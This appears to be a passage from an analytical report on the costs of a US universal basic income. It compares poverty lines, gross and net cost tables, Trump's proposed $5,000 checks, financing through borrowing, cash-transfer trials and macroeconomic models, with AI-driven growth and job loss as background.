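Green's formula in effect produces a relative poverty line. Winship reports that the average household spent about $10,000 on food in both 1960 and 2023, after adjusting for inflation. If food spending stays flat while total spending doubles, the food share halves and the line doubles. In Noahpinion's extreme example, if Americans became so rich that food took 0.0001% of their income, the formula would set the poverty line at a million times the cost of a basic diet. Smith calculates that with the corrected food share,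 Green's line is about 64% of the median income of a family of four, close to the 60% that many relative measures use.

The SPM falls somewhere between the two. It rises when the median family spends more on housing or food, but spending on these basics tends to grow more slowly than income. In 2025 the SPM thresholds rose by between 4.4% and 6.3%, while consumer prices rose by about 2.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Part of the difference arose because the basics in the SPM went up in price faster, by 3.4%. An AI boom could widen this price gap. If software and manufactured goods got much cheaper while rents kept rising, overall inflation might be close to zero, and a payment indexed to it would buy less and less housing.

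Relative lines also depend on who gets the growth. In the scenario from Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner in which the top fifth receives all of the additional income, the median stays the same, and so does a line based on it. A payment tied to that line would then shrink as a share of GDP as inequality widened. A UBI can also raise a relative line by itself. A two-adult household would receive $24,000 a year from a payment of $1,000 a month, and if that raised the median, the line would rise by half as much.

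Winship defends fixed lines because they show whether people can buy more than before. By that standard, growth and government benefits have greatly reduced poverty over long periods. He cites a study by Burkhauser, Corinth, Elwell and Larrimore that sets a line at which 19.5% of Americans were poor in 1963 and adjusts it only for inflation. By 2019, just 1.6% were below that line, counting taxes and benefits such as health insurance. The argument for a relative line is that what people need to take part in society changes. The SPM now includes internet service, which did not exist when Orshansky developed her poverty thresholds.

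Growth doesn't reach everyone, even when the poverty line stays fixed. The share of Americans with cash incomes below half the official line rose from 3.7% in 1975 to 5.0% in 2024, as Horpedahl notes in Economist Writing Every Day, although real GDP per person more than doubled. Those figures exaggerate the hardship because they leave out food aid and tax credits. But more than half of the people in poverty in 2025 lived in families where nobody worked, according to the Congressional Research Service, and higher wages do little for them directly.

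A promise to end poverty with AI-driven growth is much easier to keep if "poverty" means today's official line. Musk's "universal high income" suggests a standard closer to a relative one, and a fixed $1,361 a month would look meager in a country where the typical income had doubled.

### A worldwide payment

The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3.00 per person per day, or about $91 a month. According to the Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), staff converted the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into a common currency and rounded the median, which was Burkina Faso's $3.04. The Bank also publishes lines of $4.20 a day ($128 a month), typical of lower-middle-income countries, and $8.30 a day ($252 a month), typical of upper-middle-income countries.

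Even this kind of line can rise by more than inflation. The World Bank says the increase of about 40% from the previous line, $2.15, was much larger than price changes alone would explain. Poor countries had improved their surveys, recorded more consumption, and set higher national lines. The revisions raised the 2022 count of people in extreme poverty by 125 million, although no one had become poorer.

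The new total was 838 million people, or 10.5% of the world's population in fundsforNGOs' *World Bank Revises Global Poverty Figures Upward with New Data* (2025), which implies a population of about 8.0 billion. Paying all of them the extreme-poverty line would cost:

> $3.00 × 365 days × 8.0 billion people = $8.8 trillion a year

Paying everyone $3.00 a day would cost about 6% of world output, which was roughly $150 trillion in 2021, measured in the same purchasing-power-adjusted dollars as the poverty lines. Paying everyone $8.30 a day would cost $24 trillion, or 16%. Paying $3.00 a day only to the 838 million people below that line would cost at most $0.9 trillion, and topping up their incomes to $3.00 would cost less, since most of them already have some income.

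The $8.8 trillion can't be compared directly with the US federal budget of $6.7 trillion because it is in purchasing-power-parity (PPP) dollars, which the World Bank uses to correct for differences in prices between countries. One PPP dollar is the amount of local money that buys what a dollar buys in the United States. If prices in a poor country are 40% of the American level, a donor can provide $3.00 of purchasing power there for $1.20 at the market exchange rate. Providing the same purchasing power in the United States would cost the full $3.00, which is about a fifteenth of what the Census threshold allows a person living alone a day.

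To estimate the cost in budget dollars, one would have to convert each country's payments at its own price level and then adjust them for inflation since 2021, because the $3.00 is in 2021 prices. The conversion would make the program much cheaper in most poor countries, while the inflation adjustment would raise the cost.

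## Gross cost of a monthly payment compared with the federal budget

The gross cost of a basic income counts every dollar the government sends out, including dollars that recipients later pay back in tax. With 267 million adults, each $100 a month costs $320 billion a year. The table uses 2024 figures.

| Monthly payment to every adult | Gross cost per year | Share of federal spending | Share of GDP |
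|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $1.6 trillion | 24% | 5.5% |
| $1,000 | $3.2 trillion | 48% | 10.9% |
| $1,330 (poverty guideline) | $4.3 trillion | 63% | 14.5% |
| $10,000 | $32.0 trillion | 476% | 109% |

The Treasury Department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Summary through September 2025* puts 2024 spending at $6,735 billion. That total is slightly low because the fiscal year began on a weekend, so $72 billion of payments went out early and counted toward 2023, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). Counting them in 2024 would lower the cost of $1,000 a month as a share of spending from 47.6% to 47.1%.

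If the federal government had closed every program in 2024, including the military, and stopped paying interest on its debt, it could have used the same money to pay every adult about $2,100 a month. But it borrowed more than a quarter of that money, and its revenue alone would have covered about $1,535 a month.

Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost more than Social Security and Medicare, the two largest federal programs, combined. Harring (2026), in *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2 trillion for fiscal 2026*, puts Social Security at nearly $1.7 trillion and Medicare, the health insurance program for the elderly, at almost $1.1 trillion.

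### Outdated budget figures

Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* puts the cost of a basic income of $10,000 a year at $3 trillion, "equivalent to about three-fourths of the federal budget." That share implies a budget of $4 trillion, roughly what the government spent in 2017. The same $3 trillion is about 44.5% of 2024 spending and 41% of fiscal 2026 spending. Applying the three-fourths share to the 2026 budget would overstate the program's cost as $5.5 trillion.

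The $3 trillion estimate also looks outdated. That is enough to pay 300 million people $10,000 each, but 340 million people lived in the United States in 2024. Paying all of them would cost $3.4 trillion, or about half of that year's federal spending. Paying only adults would cost $2.7 trillion, or 40% of federal spending.

Even with up-to-date numbers, a program's share of the budget can fall without the program becoming easier to afford. Reuters reports that federal spending rose by $386 billion between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, and that debt service accounted for $144 billion of the increase. Higher interest costs enlarge the budget, so a new program takes a smaller share of it, but they also leave less money to pay for the program. Measuring the program's cost as a share of GDP avoids this problem.

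### Who receives the payment

The next table keeps the payment at $1,000 a month and changes who gets it. The number of adult citizens is a Census Bureau estimate cited in *Donald Trump dangles $5,000 checks in last speech before midterms* (Matthews, 2026).

| Recipients | Number of people | Gross cost per year | Share of federal spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult citizens | 245.3 million | $2.9 trillion | 44% | 10.0% |
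| All adults | 267 million | $3.2 trillion | 48% | 10.9% |
| All adults, and children at half rate | 340.1 million | $3.6 trillion | 54% | 12.4% |
| Everyone at the full rate | 340.1 million | $4.1 trillion | 61% | 13.9% |

Limiting the payment to citizens cuts the cost by about 8% and excludes about 22 million adults. Whether children are included affects the cost more. Santens's proposal of $1,400 a month for each adult and $500 for each child would have cost $4.92 trillion in 2024, almost exactly the federal government's revenue that year.

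An income limit saves far more. In late 2025, President Trump suggested paying people a "tariff dividend" of at least $2,000. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a Washington group that campaigns for smaller deficits, estimated in *Tariff Dividends Could Cost $600 Billion Per Year* that the payments could cost $600 billion a year if they followed the design of the pandemic checks, which went to both adults and children. Erica York of the Tax Foundation, quoted by PolitiFact, assumed that only adults earning less than $100,000 would qualify. She counted 150 million of them and estimated the cost at nearly $300 billion, about half of the committee's figure.

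Paying those 150 million people $1,000 a month would cost $1.8 trillion a year. But the payment would no longer be universal, and a worker whose salary rose from $99,000 to $101,000 would lose $12,000 unless the government phased the payments out.

### Trump's $5,000 check

On September 9, 2026, at the Republican midterm convention in Dallas, Trump promised a single $5,000 "dividend" to every adult citizen if his party kept both houses of Congress. Unlike a basic income, the payment would not recur. Within days, several economists and reporters estimated its cost at $1.15 trillion to $1.35 trillion.

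The estimates differ because they count different people. Matthews multiplies $5,000 by 245.3 million adult citizens and gets about $1.22 trillion. York, in *No, Tariffs Can't Fund $5,000 Dividends to All Adult US Citizens*, counts 250 million eligible voters and gets $1.25 trillion. Irwin (2026), in *The macroeconomics of $5K checks*, counts 260 million adult citizens and gets $1.3 trillion. That count looks too high, since it would leave only about 7 million noncitizens among adults in 2024. Baker (2026), in *Donald Trump's Latest Joke*, counts all of the roughly 270 million people over 18, including noncitizens, and gets $1.35 trillion.

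Both ends of the range come from Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model. He estimated a cost of $1.35 trillion if all adults were paid and $1.15 trillion if households with incomes above $400,000 got nothing, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Trump's $5,000 'dividend' is really a $1.15 trillion hole in the deficit*. Vice President JD Vance had said the wealthy wouldn't be paid, but the $400,000 threshold was Smetters's guess.

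The income limit probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Saving $200 billion means excluding 40 million adults, or about 15% of them, but Quartz reports that an income of $250,000 is enough to put a household in the top 10%. The lower figure presumably excludes noncitizens as well.

Nobody in the administration produced a detailed plan to pay for the checks. Matthews reports that Trump suggested economic growth, Vance pointed to tariffs, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned revenue from other government initiatives. At the 2024 ratio of revenue to GDP, GDP would have had to grow by about $7 trillion to bring in the $1.22 trillion cost in a year. York estimates that the new tariffs will raise about $125 billion in 2027, a tenth of the cost. That is less than importers will pay, because tariffs discourage imports and reduce the income subject to other taxes. The Committee for a Responsible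 Federal Budget's *"Election Dividends" Would Explode Deficit and Worsen Inflation* adds that deficit projections already include the tariff money, so spending it on checks would still increase the deficit.

The government would therefore have had to borrow. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *$5,000 Dividends Would Cost $1.2 Trillion* projects a 2027 deficit of $3.1 trillion with the checks, or 9.4% of GDP. The primary deficit, which excludes interest, would rise from $780 billion to $2 trillion. Baker expected a deficit of more than $3.8 trillion, close to 12% of GDP, mainly because he also counted over $600 billion in extra military spending that Trump wanted.

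The economists expected higher inflation too. Smetters estimated that people would spend about $400 billion of the money, roughly a third, within two quarters, and that this would add 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points to inflation over a year. He declined to forecast interest rates because the effect would depend on how the Treasury and the Federal Reserve responded. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget thought rates would probably rise because the Federal Reserve would react to inflation and investors would react to the larger debt.

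The checks would have needed legislation, which would have required 60 votes in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Reality check -- you probably won't get a $5,000 Trump check* (2026). Kevin Hassett had raised the possibility of using reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. Gioino's *Trump promised every adult $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November, so Trump's condition wasn't met.

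Each year, a basic income of $1,000 a month for the same adult citizens would cost 2.4 times as much as the checks. Smetters's inflation estimate doesn't apply directly to a basic income, because people tend to save much of a windfall but would probably spend most of an income they expected to continue.

### Borrowing and creating money

If the government raises taxes to pay for a basic income, taxpayers have less to spend and recipients have more. Total spending may rise somewhat, because people with low incomes usually spend more of each extra dollar, but much of the spending moves from one group to another.

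Borrowing doesn't force anyone to cut back at first. Buyers of government bonds mostly use their savings and get an asset in return, while recipients spend more. If workers and machines are idle, firms can produce more to meet the extra demand. If not, prices rise, and the Federal Reserve is likely to raise interest rates until higher borrowing costs lead other people to buy fewer houses and firms to invest less. Recipients then get goods and services that others give up, even though Congress hasn't chosen who will go without.

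The state of the economy therefore matters a great deal. Irwin compares Trump's proposal with the $1.9 trillion stimulus of early 2021, which included checks of $1,400. Unemployment was higher then, the debt was lower and inflation hadn't yet taken off, but the stimulus still contributed to the inflation of 2021 and 2022. In September 2026 the economy was at full employment, and Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, told Irwin it was "a strange time to be stimulating the economy."

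Borrowing for a permanent program also builds up interest. When Irwin wrote, the government was paying 4.92% on ten-year bonds, so borrowing $1.22 trillion for one round of checks would cost about $60 billion a year in interest. Borrowing $3.2 trillion every year for ten years would add $32 trillion to a national debt of $40 trillion. Interest on the added debt would be about $1.6 trillion a year, more than the government now spends on all its debt service.

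Fast growth could make such borrowing sustainable. If GDP in dollars grows at a rate g, the debt stays the same size relative to the economy when:

> deficit as a share of GDP = (debt ÷ GDP) × g ÷ (1 + g)

Maya MacGuineas, president of the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, says the debt is about the size of the economy. At that level, the fiscal 2026 deficit of 6.2% of GDP requires growth of 6.6% a year, including inflation, to keep the debt from rising as a share of GDP. Borrowing to pay every adult $1,000 a month would raise the deficit to about 16% of GDP and the required growth to nearly 20%. The required growth would fall over time if the payment stayed at $1,000 while GDP grew. Higher interest rates would raise it, and they are likely in a boom because firms compete for funds to invest.

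The Federal Reserve could also create the money to buy the bonds. Interest rates might not rise at first, but recipients would still compete for the same goods. To restrain inflation, the Federal Reserve would have to pay banks more interest on the new money or sell the bonds to private savers. Either way, the public sector would pay interest, much as if it had borrowed from savers in the first place.

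### When higher output can absorb the spending

Musk's argument that federal checks won't cause inflation concerns the balance between money and goods. Economists often describe it with this identity:

> money supply × times each dollar is spent per year = price level × real output

The US money supply, counting cash and most bank deposits, was about $21.5 trillion at the end of 2024. Creating $3.2 trillion to pay every adult $1,000 a month would increase it by 15% in the first year. If people spent each dollar as often as before, real output would also have to grow by 15% to keep prices level. Musk's claim could therefore hold in the models of explosive growth, but not at the 1.8% growth that CBO projects.

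In practice people don't always spend money at the same speed, so it also helps to look directly at who buys the additional output. If AI adds $3 trillion to GDP, someone already receives that $3 trillion as wages, profits or rent. They may spend all of it, or invest it in more data centers. A payment that the government doesn't finance with taxes avoids pushing up prices only if, starting from full employment:

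> extra spending by recipients ≤ extra output − extra spending by everyone else

Suppose recipients spend 80% of a $1,000 monthly payment, or $2.6 trillion a year. At CBO's growth rate, the economy would need almost five years to add that much output, and in the meantime nobody else, including firms and the rest of the government, could consume or invest more. At 10% growth it would take less than a year, but an economy growing that fast would also need to reinvest a large part of its output.

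The condition is easiest to meet if AI replaces many workers and the profits go to people who save most of them. Displaced workers would spend less, and firms would have trouble selling what their machines could make. Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, argues in Quartz that basic income would solve this problem by giving people the money to buy the output. This seems to be the best case for paying with borrowed or created money. Once demand recovered, any further increase would face the same limit.

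Ford also worries that AI might put people out of work before it adds much to output, and that the resulting recession could slow AI development. Borrowing could still help, as it can in any recession, but mainly because workers and machines would be idle.

Recipients also need to want the things that AI makes plentiful, which may not include housing.

### Replacing existing programs

Some proposals would replace existing benefits with a basic income, but the programs that help people with low incomes are too small to pay for much of it. Food stamps and Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which supports poor people who are elderly or disabled, together cost about $160 billion in 2024, enough to pay every adult $50 a month.

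Many people who rely on Supplemental Security Income (SSI) and food stamps would gain little or lose money if a payment of $1,000 a month replaced both. In 2024 SSI paid a person living alone up to $943 a month, so anyone who received the maximum and more than $57 a month in food stamps would be worse off.

Social Security and Medicare are large enough to matter. The table shows the fiscal 2026 spending that Harring reports, divided among 270 million adults.

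| Program ended | Money freed per year | Monthly payment it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security | $1.7 trillion | $525 |
| Medicare | $1.1 trillion | $340 |
| Both | $2.8 trillion | $864 |

Even ending both Social Security and Medicare wouldn't quite pay for $1,000 a month. Social Security pays about 70 million people an average of roughly $2,000 a month, so replacing it with $1,000 would halve a typical recipient's benefit, and they would also have to buy health insurance. Seriously ill people would lose the most, because Medicare spends far more on them than on the average member. Acemoglu, quoted by Quartz, calls replacing all other social welfare with a UBI a "terrible idea", partly because it could take care away from people with severe health conditions to send money to billionaires.

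A milder version would keep Medicare and reduce each person's Social Security benefit by the amount of the basic income. If the basic income were $1,000 a month, someone with a $2,000 monthly benefit would get $1,000 from each program, the same total as before. The reduction could save at most about $0.8 trillion a year, a quarter of the gross cost. Retirees with benefits above $1,000 would gain nothing from the basic income but could still have to pay taxes to finance it for everyone else.

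## Net cost after taxes, and its dependence on recipients' other income

If a government sends someone $16,000 and raises that person's taxes by $16,000, the person is no better or worse off financially, but the program's gross cost rises by $16,000. Net cost is the gross cost minus the new taxes that recipients pay, counting each recipient's new taxes only up to the size of their own payment. It therefore measures how much money the program moves from some people to others.

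In the journal *Basic Income Studies*, the political philosopher and economist Karl Widerquist and a co-author estimate the net cost of paying each adult in the United States $16,000 a year and each child $8,000. The gross cost is $4.86 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government collected in 2024. Their best estimate of the net cost is $783.7 billion, about a sixth of the gross cost.

### Take-back rates and break-even points

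To isolate the cost of the payment, Widerquist and the co-author imagine a new tax on all other income, with a take-back rate of 50%. For any household:

> net benefit = basic income − (take-back rate × other income)

The net benefit reaches zero at the break-even point:

> break-even point = basic income ÷ take-back rate

A parent with one child receives $24,000, so this family breaks even at $48,000.

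| Other income | New tax | Net benefit | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | $19,000 | $29,000 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 | $34,000 |
| $30,000 | $15,000 | $9,000 | $39,000 |
| $40,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | $44,000 |
| $48,000 | $24,000 | $0 | $48,000 |

Someone living alone breaks even at $32,000, and a couple with two children at $96,000. The imaginary tax stops at the break-even point, so no household pays more in that tax than it receives in basic income.

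A guaranteed income with the same take-back rate would leave each family with as much money as a universal basic income. The government could send the parent who earns $30,000 a check for $24,000 and collect $15,000 in tax, or it could send $9,000. Either way, the family ends up with $39,000.

The take-back rate has a large effect on the cost. The next table shows what happens to an adult living alone with a basic income of $16,000.

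| Take-back rate | Break-even point | Net benefit at $20,000 of earnings | Kept from an extra $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $64,000 | $11,000 | $75 |
| 50% | $32,000 | $6,000 | $50 |
| 75% | $21,333 | $1,000 | $25 |

A government can't combine a generous payment, a low take-back rate and a low net cost. A low rate rewards work but makes the program expensive, because more people gain from it and each of them keeps more. Raising the rate enough to make the program cheap leaves people with low earnings little reason to earn more.

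### Adding up the households

Widerquist and a co-author estimated the net cost in two ways. The simpler method uses Census tables that sort households into income brackets $5,000 wide. It treats each bracket as one large household, applies the equation, and stops at $70,000, where the average household breaks even. The total is $601.3 billion, or $605.5 billion after adding 0.7% for administration.

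This method understates the program's cost when households differ from the average. For a single person earning $50,000, who is well past the break-even point, the equation gives a net benefit of minus $9,000, which the method wrongly subtracts from the cost. A couple with two children and an income of $90,000 would gain $3,000, but the method leaves this out because it stops at an income of $70,000.

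The better method applies the equation to each household in the Census Bureau's annual income survey and adds up only the positive results. The total is $783.7 billion, or 2.67% of GDP and 11.6% of federal spending. About $112 billion of it goes to households with incomes of $70,000 or more, mostly large ones.

Of the $4.86 trillion the government sends out, roughly $3 trillion goes to households above their break-even points, and they pay all of it back in taxes. The other $1.8 trillion goes to the 50.4 million households below their break-even points. These households pay back just over $1 trillion and keep the rest, an average of about $15,500 each. They contain 130 million people, and the payment would reduce the official poverty rate from 10.6% to about zero.

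Two assumptions lower the figure. The calculation pools the income of everyone in a household, so a stay-at-home parent whose partner earns $150,000 counts as paying back the whole basic income. If the new tax were based only on each person's own income, that parent would keep all $16,000. The calculation also applies the 50% tax to existing benefits, because it uses survey data on total income. A retiree who lives alone on $24,000 of Social Security would get $16,000 and pay back $12,000, for a net gain of $4,000. Exempting Social Security from the new tax would be more popular but cost more.

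A larger payment raises the net cost faster than the gross cost. Increasing the payment by half, to $24,000 per adult and $12,000 per child, multiplies the net cost by about two and a half, to $1.93 trillion, or 6.59% of GDP. Each household gets more, and the break-even point for someone living alone rises from $32,000 to $48,000, so 75 million households gain instead of 50 million.

### The fall since 1967

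Widerquist and a co-author repeated the household calculation for every year back to 1967, keeping the payment's buying power the same. The table shows the results for selected years, in 2024 dollars.

| Year | Net cost | GDP | Net cost as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | $756 billion | $8.1 trillion | 9.35% |
| 1980 | $720 billion | $10.9 trillion | 6.61% |
| 1995 | $779 billion | $15.7 trillion | 4.95% |
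| 2005 | $809 billion | $20.9 trillion | 3.86% |
| 2010 | $946 billion | $21.6 trillion | 4.37% |
| 2024 | $784 billion | $29.3 trillion | 2.67% |

The net cost in dollars barely changed over 57 years, while GDP grew 3.6-fold. This is probably the best historical evidence for the claim that growth makes a basic income affordable. The population also grew by about 70%, so the net cost per resident fell by roughly two fifths, as incomes rose and families had fewer children.

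The trend depends on the payment buying no more in 2024 than it did in 1967. Widerquist and a co-author note that the cost of a payment tied to median income would probably not fall as much. The trend also depends on growth raising the incomes of at least some households near the bottom. From 2005 to 2010, which included a deep recession, GDP grew slightly, but the net cost rose by 17% because more households had low incomes. An AI boom that raised GDP but put many people out of work could increase the net cost much more for the same reason.

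### Financing and stacked tax rates

The estimate covers what net recipients gain but leaves open who pays for it. Households above their break-even points would have to pay back their own basic incomes and cover another $784 billion, or about $3,700 per person. Widerquist and a co-author list possible sources, including taxes on land, wealth, pollution, capital gains and high incomes, and cuts to other spending, but don't choose among them.

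They also leave out how the take-back would combine with existing taxes, which would push the rates on some families very high. A couple with two children would pay the 50% take-back rate and 7.65% in payroll taxes from the first dollar of wages. Federal income tax would add 10% above $29,200 and 12% from about $54,000, bringing the total to 69.65%. If the couple's earnings rose from $35,000 to $50,000, they would keep only about $5,000 of the increase. At $96,000 the take-back would stop, and their rate would fall to 19.65%. State income taxes and the loss of food aid or other benefits could push the rates on low earnings higher still.

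Critics of net-cost estimates object that the government still has to collect the gross sum. Federal revenue would have to roughly double, and high tax rates may lead people to work less, hide income or arrange their affairs to avoid the tax. Widerquist and the co-author reply that the gross figure is "not a cost in any meaningful sense", because most of the money goes to and from the same people. This is largely right, since the guaranteed income would send out five sixths less money and leave every household with the same final income as the basic income would.

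But switching to a guaranteed income doesn't remove the high rates. The parent with one child still keeps only 50 cents of each extra dollar, whether the government calls the other 50 cents a tax or a benefit reduction.

Widerquist and his co-author accept that policymakers would probably want to lower the combined rates, which would raise the net cost. They reply that everyone below the break-even point pays less tax overall after subtracting the basic income, which is true by definition. They also argue that the highest rates apply to relatively few people over a fairly narrow range of income. This seems too optimistic, because the couple with two children faces a rate above 57% on all its earnings up to $96,000, which is more than the median household earns.

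### If many people lose their jobs

The net cost is low mainly because most American households have other income. Suppose 50 million adults who live alone and each earn more than $32,000 lose all of their income. Before, each paid back the full $16,000. Now each keeps it, so the net cost rises by:

> 50 million × $16,000 = $800 billion

The net cost would double to about $1.58 trillion, or 5.4% of 2024 GDP. The government would send out the same $4.86 trillion as before and get $800 billion less of it back. It would also lose revenue from existing taxes. If each of these people had earned $40,000, their federal income tax and their own share of payroll taxes would have come to almost $300 billion.

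Fewer than 40 million Americans live alone, so this is only an illustration. In shared households, the cost of a lost job depends on the other members' income.

| Household before the job loss | Net benefit before | Net benefit after one person loses all earnings | Rise in net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adult, $20,000 | $6,000 | $16,000 | $10,000 |
| One adult, $40,000 | $0 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
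| Couple, $40,000 each | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Couple, $80,000 each | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Couple with two children, $60,000 each | $0 | $18,000 | $18,000 |

Lost income raises the net cost only if it falls below the break-even point. A single programmer who loses a salary of $150,000 adds $16,000 to the net cost, the same as a clerk who loses $40,000. A pay cut from $50,000 to $35,000 adds nothing, but one from $35,000 to $20,000 adds $6,000. The first wave of job losses might therefore cost less than in the illustration, if it mostly hits well-paid people with working partners. Job losses cost more when they reach both partners. If the second partner in the $80,000 couple also lost their job, the net cost would rise by $32,000.

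If nobody had any other income, there would be no household income to tax. The net cost would then equal the gross cost of $4.86 trillion, or 16.6% of 2024 GDP, and the money would have to come from companies, foreign owners or state-owned assets. This is an extreme case, and the economy might be much larger by then. But the 2.67% figure is for an economy in which most people work, so it can't simply be applied to one in which AI has replaced them.

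### Cash trials in the United States

A similar problem arises if recipients choose to work less. The estimate holds everyone's income constant, but people who earn less because of the basic income would pay less of it back in taxes.

Economists give two reasons to expect some reduction in work. People with more money can afford to work less (the income effect), and a take-back rate lowers the reward for each extra hour (the substitution effect). Nearly all recent trials measure only the income effect, because participants received cash and paid no new tax on their earnings.

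The most informative of them is the OpenResearch trial that Altman helped fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Illinois and Texas, whose household incomes averaged about $29,900. The researchers randomly chose who received the $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023. They combined surveys with employers' reports to state agencies and time diaries on a phone app, and 96% of participants answered the last main survey. Pathways to Work, a federal review of research on employment programs, rates the study's design "High".

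The payments reduced employment by 4.1 percentage points and participants' working time by one to two hours a week. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Participants earned about $1,800 a year less than the control group, not counting the payments, and each household's other income fell by about 28 cents for every dollar it received. The size of the employment effect is uncertain, because surveys alone show a drop of 2.3 points, while the agencies' records, which miss some gig and contract work, show 6.6 points.

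Recipients used the extra time mostly for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in recipients' job quality and no significant increase in degrees or new businesses. The effects on work grew during the trial, though they may have shrunk again as the payments neared their end. A permanent payment could therefore have a larger effect than a three-year one.

These numbers give a rough correction to the net cost. If the households that gain $784 billion reduced their other income by 28 cents for each dollar they gained, they would earn about $220 billion less. At a 50% take-back rate, they would pay back $110 billion less, raising the net cost to about $890 billion, or 3% of GDP, a noticeable but modest increase. The calculation leaves out any effect of the take-back rate itself on recipients' other income, and any response from the people who pay the extra taxes.

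Results from other trials vary widely. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a paper from the center-right American Enterprise Institute, counted 122 US pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid a total of $481 million to about 41,000 people. Thirty of them assigned people at random and published results on employment. In those 30, the payments raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but the estimates ranged from a fall of 19 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 points in Denver.

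Such a wide range is to be expected from small studies. Half of the thirty had 151 recipients or fewer, and in a typical trial more than a third of the participants dropped out. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, the average effect was a fall of 3.2 points.

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (BIG:LEAP) | 3,202 | $1,000 a month for 12 months | −4 points |
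| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | up to $400 a month for 9 months | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch, Illinois and Texas | 1,000 | $1,000 a month for 3 years | −4.1 points |
| Compton, California | 695 | about $450 a month for 2 years | −5 points |

A large trial can still have flaws, and the Los Angeles trial lost 55% of its original sample. But three of the four large trials agree fairly well, and Corinth and Mayhew find that the results match older research on how people respond to extra income. Baby's First Years, which gave 400 new mothers $333 a month for over six years, is a partial exception. It lasted longer than the others and found no clear effect on the mothers' employment.

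Studies of payments outside trials disagree too. Alaska's annual dividend had no effect on work in one study that Corinth and Mayhew cite and a modest negative effect in another. American lottery winners cut their earnings by 52 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income. But lottery players may not be typical. Vivalt and colleagues point out that they tend to have higher incomes and take more risks than the people a guaranteed income would target.

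### The negative income tax experiments

The experiments that most resemble the scheme in the net-cost estimate are the US government's tests of a negative income tax, which is a guaranteed income run through the tax system. The tests ran from 1968 into the early 1980s in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle and Denver. Researchers randomly assigned families to different guarantees and take-back rates, which were mostly between 30% and 70%. About 8,700 people took part, according to Corinth and Mayhew.

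These families therefore faced both the income effect and the substitution effect. Husbands cut their hours by roughly 5%, single mothers by somewhat over 10% and wives by around 20%. Some of the reduction may have been underreporting, because families received more if they reported lower earnings.

The larger responses suggest that the take-back rate matters as well as the payment, so the $110 billion correction may be too small. But far fewer married women had jobs when the experiments were run, and a wife's wages were more often a second income that a family could do without. Corinth and Mayhew leave these experiments out of their averages because the payments fell as earnings rose, and they also doubt whether the results still hold. The experiments are still the closest evidence there is on the narrower question of what a 50% take-back rate does.

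### Models of the whole economy

No trial can show what happens when everyone receives a payment for life and taxes rise to fund it, so economists use simulations. In *Universal Basic Income*, Daruich and Fernández (2022) built a model in which people choose how much to work, save, study and invest in their children. They simulated giving every adult $1,000 a month in 2020 dollars, funded by a higher tax on wages.

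In these results, the basic income raises the average marginal tax rate on wages (the rate on an extra dollar earned) by 28.6 percentage points immediately and by another 6.1 points later. Hours worked fall by about 17% among college graduates and 23% among other workers. The capital stock shrinks by 27%, and GDP ends up 19.9% lower. Inequality in after-tax income falls by half, but people born into the new economy are worse off on average, by the equivalent of losing 22% of their consumption in the old one. For people who are already adults when the policy starts, the equivalent loss is 6%.

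Half of the fall in GDP comes from the smaller capital stock, since people save less when they have a guaranteed income and lower wages after tax. When Daruich and Fernández kept the capital stock and the interest rate fixed in another run, today's adults gained 2.4% on average, and the loss to later generations shrank to 4.2%. Parents' investment in their children's skills also matters a lot, because higher taxes on wages make skills less valuable. These long-run effects are the main reason the model's results are so much worse than those of the trials.

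The model also uses data from around 2000, when the country was poorer and the payment would have cost 18% of GDP. The same real payment would cost about 13% of 2024 GDP, so the tax increase would be considerably smaller, and more growth would reduce it further.

The choice of tax can reverse the conclusion. When Daruich and Fernández financed the payment with a consumption tax, every generation gained on average, but they attribute the gain to the switch away from taxing wages and think the basic income itself reduced it. Luduvice, in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs*, also models a payment of $1,000 a month financed by a consumption tax. People in the model work less and output falls, but average welfare rises. According to Daruich and Fernández, parents in that model have no influence on their children's skills, so it leaves out one of the largest losses in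 their own model.

Both models predict that output would fall, so the disagreement is mainly about whether a more equal and secure society is worth the lost output. Neither model includes AI companies, so neither gives a reliable number for a program financed by taxes on them.

### The AEI critique and the case of falling demand for labor

After the November 2026 election, Kevin Corinth, who co-wrote the review of pilots, and Joshua Bandoch of the Competitive Enterprise Institute urged the new Democratic Congress to reject a basic income. Corinth (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment*, warns that nationwide payments could cost trillions of dollars a year, revive inflation and weaken the incentive to work, and recommends work incentives, job training and apprenticeships instead.

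"Trillions" is right for the gross cost, but far too high for the net cost of a poverty-line payment in today's economy. The inflation warning applies mainly to payments that the government doesn't finance with taxes. The large trials support Corinth on the direction of the effect on work, but the effect they found is moderate. About 19 in 20 people did not change whether they had a job.

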